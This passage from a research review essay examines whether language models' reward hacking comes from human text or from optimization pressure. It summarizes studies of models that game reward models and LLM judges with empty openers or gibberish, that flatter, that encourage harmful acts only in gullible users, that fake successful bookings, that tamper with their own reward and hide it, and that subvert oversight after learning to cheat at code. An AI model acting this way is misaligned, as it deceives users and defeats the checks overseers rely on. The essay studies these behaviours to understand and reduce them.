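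They conclude that methods tested on deliberately trained deception may not work on deception that training produces by accident. The probe may also have failed for a simpler reason. The sleeper agent had learned to write flawed code on cue, so its internal activity could indicate when it was doing so. A model that has learned which programs pass easy tests may not represent its wrong programs as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. Liang's shopping assistant would be a better subject for such a probe, because its answers to multiple-choice questions differed from what it told the customer.

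## Does reward training find exploits that human text does not suggest?

If human text is the main source of rater exploits, the exploits should resemble things people do and shouldn't depend on the particular flaws of the reward a developer uses. For example, a model that only absorbed flattery from the internet should behave the same whether its developer rewards heart reactions or thumbs-up ratings.

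### An exploit shaped by the heart button

Users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 percent of its replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. People often leave a heart as a pleasant conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

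The language model said goodbye more often as hearts were given more weight in the reward. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent at zero weight to 2.0 percent at 0.1 and 2.8 percent at 0.3. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In one high-scoring reply, it answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

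Every sentence in these replies is ordinary English, but people rarely say goodbye to someone who has just arrived. The exploit also depends on how people use one button. A reward based on whether users continued the conversation would probably have discouraged it.

Han and colleagues tested the models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one. The goodbyes can't explain much of this increase. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, so even if each of those extra replies was twice as likely to earn a heart, hearts would have risen by only about 2 percent. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which users evidently liked, although helpfulness scores fell by 16 percent. The models' goodbyes exploited the reward model, but the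 study doesn't show that they made users more likely to give hearts.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model kept apologizing until its training collapsed. Apologizing is a human habit, but the language model did it excessively because of a flaw in this particular reward model.

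### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

If only some users reward bad behaviour, a model can get more reward by treating them differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would teach a model to do this.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

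In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, violence or an urge to steal. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the therapist could win high ratings from them with harmful encouragement. Their profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The other users were independent and rated such replies lower. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. One trained model told a pharmacist that a plan to sell the pharmacy's medication for gambling money was "clever".

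An invented example shows why 2 percent can be enough. Suppose encouragement earns one point more than good advice from a gameable user and one point less from anyone else. Compared with always giving good advice, encouraging everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation, so a model that treated all users alike would score higher by giving good advice. Encouraging only the gameable users gains an average of 0.02 points. Although that gain is small, ideal reward training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so the pressure to encourage a gameable user is just as strong when such users are rare, provided that the model sees enough of them to recognize them.

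A follow-up test makes it unlikely that the model learned to target gullible users entirely from human text, even though that text is full of swindlers who pick out trusting victims. Williams and colleagues removed the signs of gullibility and made the two groups of users equal in size, so that they differed only in their favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

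Human writing contains no advice to encourage people who own red armbands to steal, so the model must have learned this link from the reward. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may make the model more careful. If so, what the model had learned from human text was limiting the exploit.

In another version, both groups sent the same opening messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

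The encouragement still looked human: the model wrote like a warm, supportive therapist. When the researchers let it reason before replying, it almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user. Human text can explain this style, but not the model's choice of which users to encourage.

### What safety training and filtering changed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing general safety data into each round of training. This helped little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. One likely reason is that a model can fit both sets of data by behaving well in general and badly with the users who reward it.

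The added data did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Even without that data, a model trained with a user population that was 2 percent gameable did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because those tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often worked better, but it changed the exploit in a setting where an assistant's attempts to book tickets always failed. Ordinary training taught the assistant to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. The exploit changed when the filter changed the effective reward, which is hard to explain if the exploit was a fixed habit.

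All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad replies. The results are evidence about what training does when users reward such replies, but they don't measure how many real users would. Simulated users may also reveal their type more clearly and give more consistent ratings than people do.

Targeting should also be harder when developers use paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

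### Replies that satisfy only a machine

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an exploit that should not fool an attentive person. They were training a model to answer questions, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with a reference solution. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Many were openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with nothing after them, and Qwen2.5-72B kept marking them correct.

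Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty replies, including a colon and a blank space, on other judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these replies 66 percent of the time on average, GPT-4o 10 percent, and Claude 4 less than 1 percent. How much reward the trick earns therefore depends heavily on the judge. The weakness is also easy to remove, because when they trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, these judges almost never accepted an empty reply.

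An opener is still a human phrase, and one that often comes before a correct solution. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for exploits outside human language. A language model wrote a reply, and a fixed rule turned it into nonsense by replacing each token with another. A reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning with no drift penalty trained the language model to raise that score. Knowing how to write good English helped little, because the rule turned good sentences into nonsense too.

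A reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark gave the nonsense an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. All 800 test replies scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, so training had found particular kinds of nonsense that scored well.

Reward training can therefore find exploits that no human text suggests, at least when nothing keeps the output close to human text. Output from ordinary training seems to stay much closer to it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The model still often wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

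To get stranger replies, researchers rewarded a model for text that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. This exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation. These exploits closely match the flaws of one particular reward. Attacks on one of Nvidia's two Nemotron reward models, for example, did not work on the other.

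Bukharin and colleagues also had four people compare pairs of replies without knowing which method had produced them. For the strange replies, they disagreed with the reward model's ranking in 79 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the reward model. For the overtrained model's replies, they disagreed in only 18 to 24 percent. An AI judge, Llama 405B, was much less reliable than these people. On the attack with gibberish in the middle, it caught the reward model's error in 24 percent of pairs, while people caught it in 83 percent.

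### How true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, provides the standard measurements of how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

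Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the model has drifted. The gold reward closely followed two curves:

- for best-of-*N* selection, *R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *b d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly the smaller reward model's errors cancel them. With best-of-*N*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the peak would come at about 150 samples per prompt, and choosing from more samples would make the answers worse. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1).

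Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length well after it had stopped helping. Random errors alone wouldn't produce the fall. If the smaller reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both varying equally and following a bell curve, half of any gain in the score would be real, so stronger selection would still improve the answers.

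All the language models in this study were trained on human text and then on example answers written by people, and the gold reward still fell. Starting from human writing therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. The curves show that the answers got worse, but not whether they became less like human writing.

The study also used a stand-in for the human reward instead of human raters, and measured how the training reward diverges from it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between raters' labels and what people want, which is the gap a model uses when it exploits raters.

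Later work has extended the result, still mostly with stand-ins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning. Training brought their scores close to perfect while answer accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain came from style.

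In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the limit depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. In a simplified model, they proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

*σ* √(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

Here *K* is the allowed drift, measured by KL divergence, and *M* is the number of comparisons. *σ* is how much answers vary in true reward, and *p* is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. More drift lets training choose more selectively, but the comparisons contain limited information about which answers are good. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit.

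The logarithm grows slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (*p* = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only 37 percent. To use twice as much drift productively, a developer would need to roughly square the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. The peak reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, although log *M* itself fitted almost as well. If a developer keeps increasing the pressure without collecting more comparisons, the gains should therefore come increasingly from the reward model's errors, which may not appear in human text or in human raters' judgments.

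### A model that knows about reward models

A model might also learn about a reward's flaws from text rather than discover them itself. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for identifying what fine-tuning changed in a model, describes an auditing game that Samuel Marks and other researchers ran in 2025. The game's model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs, and investigators had to work out its hidden objective. In this model, the *Diff Mining* method picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the beliefs.

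A model with such beliefs wouldn't need to search long for an exploit. If it tended to write what it believed reward models prefer, it could add chocolate to a recipe on its first attempt, and training could then reinforce that behaviour. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, the belief would have raised the exploit's base rate, so the model's prior would help it find a behaviour that ordinary human habits would never suggest.

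Researchers have published many papers on reward models' preference for long or flattering answers, and a recent base model's training data probably includes some of them. That makes it harder to tell whether a model that exploits one of these flaws discovered it during reward training. Those papers can't explain why a model targeted users who liked red, because the experimenters invented the connection between colour and feedback.

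Giving a model false beliefs about what the reward favours could help separate the two sources. If a model believed that chocolate was rewarded and added it when the actual reward did not depend on it, the behaviour would have come from what the model had learned about reward models. If the actual reward penalized chocolate and the model stopped adding it, the reward would have overridden the belief.

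### Why exploits of people look human

The strangest exploits in these studies all worked on machines.

| Exploit | Source of the reward | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand hovering in front of a ball (Christiano and colleagues) | Reward model learned from people's choices between clips | Fooled them |
| Unneeded goodbyes (Han and colleagues) | Reward model trained on users' hearts | Hearts rose, but mostly for other reasons |
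| Encouraging only gameable users (Williams and colleagues) | Language models playing users | Not tested |
| Empty openers (Zhao and colleagues) | A language model as judge | Not tested |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | A reward model | Not tested |
| Repeated prompts, missing punctuation and gibberish inside replies (Bukharin and colleagues) | Disagreement between two reward models | People usually rejected them |

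People reject gibberish, so training that followed their actual approval would not reinforce it, whatever model it started from. Exploits of human raters should therefore look acceptable to people even if they come from reward gaming, and looking acceptable is only weak evidence that they come from human text. The clearest example is the robot hand, which fooled its raters without any human text to learn from.

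The target doesn't explain everything, though. Zhang's experiment shows that a reward model can score gibberish far higher than a good answer, yet models trained against reward models in the usual way tend to write readable text. Since the reward doesn't require readable text, the starting model and the limits on training must be responsible for it. Those limits matter because enough pressure can make even a very rare behaviour dominant, as the earlier example with a large *β* showed.

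People can also approve of something that no person would produce. The tangled programs in Wen's study, which passed the raters' own tests, may be an example. A model has less opportunity to do this in ordinary prose, where the rater can read everything, than when it acts as an agent out of the user's sight. None of the studies here found a passage of prose that people approved of but no person would plausibly write. Either few such passages exist, or models first trained on human text rarely generate them.

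Developers also influence which exploits the public sees. They will notice and discard a model that answers every question with "Solution", but they are less likely to catch flattery, as OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. The exploits in released models would therefore look mostly human even if training often produced strange ones.

Rater exploits are not gibberish because they have to win people's approval. That doesn't explain why models flatter so often, when other ways of winning approval might work equally well. What the model learned from human text still better explains why it flatters, while the reward better explains when it flatters and whom.

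### Separating the target from the prior

To find out which explanation matters more, researchers would need to search for strange text that people approve of. They could use very short outputs, such as one-line product descriptions, so the search could cover many unusual word combinations. In every round, people would judge a sample and the researchers would retrain the reward model on those judgements. Text that the reward model scored highly but people did not approve of would then gradually lose its advantage.

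One search would start from an ordinary language model and use the usual drift penalty. A second would start from a model with much weaker ties to human text and use no penalty. Both would run until people's approval stopped rising. The researchers would also run each search against a fixed reward model, to check that the second search could reach strange text at all.

If only the second search found strange descriptions that people liked, the human prior would be the reason exploits stay human-like. If both searches found the same familiar tricks, such as flattery and false claims, the need to please people would be enough to explain their form.

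A harmless version of the colour test could check whether models also target real raters. Researchers would ask a randomly chosen group of volunteers to give higher ratings to replies that mention the weather. In the profiles the model sees, that group would have a different favourite colour from the other volunteers. Researchers could then shrink the group from half of the volunteers to 2 percent. If the model still mentioned the weather mainly to that group, the targeting that Williams and colleagues found would not depend on simulated users.

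## Does pleasing raters lead to other kinds of reward gaming?

The boat's trick was useless outside its game, but a language model uses the same weights to review a poem and to write code, so a habit it learns from raters could appear in other work. There are two main explanations for how this could happen. The model may have learned to pursue reward in general, working out what scores well in each new task and doing that. Or, on the human-prior reading, training may have strengthened a trait the model learned from human text, such as dishonesty.

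### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known test. The test used a series of tasks, each offering a more serious way to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The final task, which the researchers used for testing but not for training, gave the model access to a version of its own code and a chance to tamper with its reward.

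After training on the earlier tasks, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A control model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. It would have tampered about 137 times at the first model's rate, so chance can't explain the difference.

The 45 cases came after training on the whole series, so they don't show what a model trained only on flattery would go on to do. Anthropic also reports that models that had learned sycophancy went on to alter checklists, and that models that had learned to alter checklists went on to tamper.

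The researchers also trained the model to stop being sycophantic, which substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. This suggests that the two behaviors are related. The link could be either a pursuit of reward or a dishonest character, since the retraining might weaken both. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change the tampering rate.

The conditions were artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a scratchpad that they said no one would read. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), treats the result as a weak positive signal, partly because such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

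### What models learn from sycophancy alone

Later experiments give less reason to think that sycophancy leads to worse behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned open models on sycophantic answers and tested them for untruthfulness, deception and compliance with harmful requests. Misalignment scores rose by less than 5 percentage points. The models also tended to become more aware that they were being evaluated, which could help a model that pursues reward. But these tests offered no reward to game, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that sycophancy makes models misaligned in general.

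Sycophancy and reward hacking can also move in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to give more consistent answers reliably reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works almost everywhere, while hacks depend on the details of a task. If one underlying drive produced both behaviours, training that weakened it should have reduced both.

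How widely a behaviour spreads depends partly on the character the model plays during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Each model learned one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts. The researchers then compared how often the behaviour appeared under that prompt and under others. The behaviour spread more widely when the training prompt kept the model closer to its default assistant character.

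They also changed that distance deliberately, by first training the model to answer a "playful" prompt as it would answer by default. This reduced how much more common sycophancy learned under the playful prompt was there than elsewhere, from 26 points to 5.6. The experiment measured whether sycophancy spreads across settings, not whether flattery leads to other kinds of gaming. Still, raters mostly judge the default assistant, so the habits they reward should spread widely.

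### Cheating at code and misbehaving elsewhere

The evidence that one behaviour spreads to others is stronger when training starts with code. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's own coding tasks, where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. They told the models about the exploits in advance, through documents or the prompt. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to subvert oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones.

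A model that wanted reward might subvert oversight so that it could keep cheating. But helping a malicious stranger would not earn it any reward in the coding tasks, so that behaviour is easier to explain as part of a character. MacDiarmid's team also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not become more broadly misaligned.

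Attempts to reproduce this with open models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got models to cheat fairly consistently in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), but misalignment varied between models and runs. One of their most misaligned models misbehaved in 12.8 percent of cases on average across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time in one of them. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, although they tried each prompt in only one run.

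Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, with five runs per condition. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. OpenAI researchers had earlier found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that learning to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the model broadly misaligned.

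Jose and Stastny then tested whether a model's existing associations determine which behaviours spread from reward hacking. Before reward training, they gave Llama 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad behaviour, and that the documents strengthened the link.

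A second set of documents created a new association by describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model judge ethical questions more by consequences. Without the documents, learning to cheat had no such effect. This change therefore depended on how the documents described cheats, and the coding reward did not favor either kind of moral reasoning.

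### Documents that describe reward hacking

Training a model on documents about reward hacking can also change how often it hacks, even when the training doesn't reward hacking. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on synthetic documents. One set described a fictional Claude that often hacks its reward, and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. The researchers then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

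| Model and measure | Before | After reading that Claude hacks | After reading that it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The prior can therefore include a model's expectations about how models like it behave. After a little reward training on answer format alone, the first set of documents also increased political sycophancy in the Haiku model, and the second set decreased it. This supports the idea that models learn a connection between flattery and other gaming from text, though the documents may have mentioned flattery as an example.

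It doesn't show whether the cause is a trait or the pursuit of reward, because the Claude that hacks in the documents is a character who wants reward. A model could learn to pursue reward by imitating this character, and then both explanations would be partly right.

The effect has limits. One of the models did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. Each set was also large, with roughly 100 million tokens on one subject. More realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, and after supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's production data the documents no longer had a significant effect on sycophancy. But the behaviour can return. In a further experiment, supervised fine-tuning left models with very little reasoning about reward. When Hu and colleagues then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged hacking,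 the models that had read about a hacking Claude sought reward substantially more than the others.

### The same reward under a different instruction

Recontextualization changes the instructions that accompany an answer in training, but not the scoring rule. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the procedure. The model first answers a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour. Developers then train it on that answer as though the prompt had allowed the misbehaviour.

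Suppose a model is told to be candid when it reviews a poem, but is then trained on the review as if it had been told that flattery is fine. If a flattering review earns a high reward, the model learns to flatter when it has permission, whereas if a candid review does, it learns to be candid even when flattery is allowed. In the paper's experiments, this training reduced sycophancy. It also reduced three other kinds of gaming, two in code and one in which chat models met the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality.

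The same scores led to different behaviour depending on the instruction, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The instruction makes a difference because the model has learned from human writing what permission means. A sentence giving permission would have meant nothing to the boat's agent. When someone flatters on request, we don't conclude that they are a flatterer. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers behind a related method similarly explains that the prompt leads the model to behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

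Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a behaviour can become tied to any prompt that stays fixed throughout training, even an arbitrary one, so that it fades when the prompt is absent. An agent trained without any human text could learn this too, for example by circling only when the screen has a red border.

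An experiment in the paper *Inoculation Prompting* suggests that the meaning of the training prompt also matters. The model was trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish. Once the prompt was removed, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. If the prompt had acted only as an arbitrary cue, it should have held back both habits.

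Answers written under a discouraging prompt probably contain less misbehaviour to begin with, which further complicates recontextualization. Even so, a developer can greatly change what a model learns from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. In their persona study, Zhao and colleagues penalized departures from a reference character during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking fell from between 42 and 55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

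### Gaming in unfamiliar tasks

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, game new tasks written by outside researchers. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. One setting directly involves approval, because a customer-service model must end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.

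They also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in all four, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, so gaming seems to spread most easily to tasks that resemble the training. Greater ability also explains some of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

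Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text. Each game that can be gamed gives an observed reward and keeps a separate hidden score for what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile.

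This resembles the lagoon example, but it is weak evidence of gaming because the prompt described neither the goal nor the reward. GPT-5-mini's observed reward also averaged 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. A model good at pursuing reward would have raced. In another game, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. Qwen mistook the interruption tile for something to collect, so it scored well on a test of whether it would accept being switched off.

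Reinforcement learning gave clearer results. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models directly on Boat Race. Before training, the models showed no gap of this kind between observed and hidden reward. After training, the two larger ones reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero, by moving back and forth over one tile. Neither bonuses for varied output nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the problem in these games. The researchers blame the models' initial competence, which came from training on human text and led them straight to the nearest reward before they had tried a full lap.

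The gridworld training shows that a language model can learn a classical exploit when doing so earns more reward, but each model exploited the same game it had trained on. The reasoning study shows gaming in tasks outside training, but not which earlier reward, if any, led to it. Neither study began with a model that had learned only to please raters.

### Telling a trait from the pursuit of reward

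A model that pursues reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy read that the grader likes some feature *f* and that another authority dislikes it, and the other copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader likes it − rate of *f* when the grader dislikes it.

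If the copies used the feature in 70 and 40 percent of their answers, the gap would be 30 points. A fixed tendency to use the feature would raise both rates equally, so it would not create a gap. OpenAI began with neutral features of coding style, where no human vice would favour either choice. It tested successive versions of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often. In separate work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models also reasoned more about grading and oversight as such training progressed.

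This is the best evidence for the pursuit of reward, and a trait such as dishonesty can't explain it. But the reward in that run was for capabilities, and training on approval might not have the same effect.

Two other results fit a trait better than a general pursuit of reward, which would predict neither of them. Jose and Stastny changed which moral outlook accompanied cheating by changing the text the model had been given beforehand. In two of the three studies that tried inoculation prompting, it stopped the broader misbehaviour but not the cheating.

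In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show that a trained trait can affect a model's behavior on some tasks even when reward overrides it on others. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for cheating at code. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks. But on short writing tasks whose prompts revealed an exploitable grading rule, it gamed less than an ordinary gpt-oss-20b given the same rewards. A strong general drive for reward should have overcome this difference, since the prompts revealed how to score well.

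The ordinary model's results suggest that much of what it learned was specific to the kind of task it was trained on. Its rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on coding problems like those in training, but only slightly on the writing tasks. This result is closer to the boat example than either explanation of spread would predict.

The evidence suggests that learning to please raters leads to other kinds of reward gaming only to a limited extent, through changes in the model's traits. Denison found that models can progress from flattery to tampering but rarely do, and sycophancy training by itself has produced little other misbehaviour. OpenAI's method could test this explanation more directly on a model trained mainly for approval. If the model stopped flattering raters once it believed they disliked flattery, it would be pursuing their approval, whereas if it continued, flattery would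 have become one of its traits.
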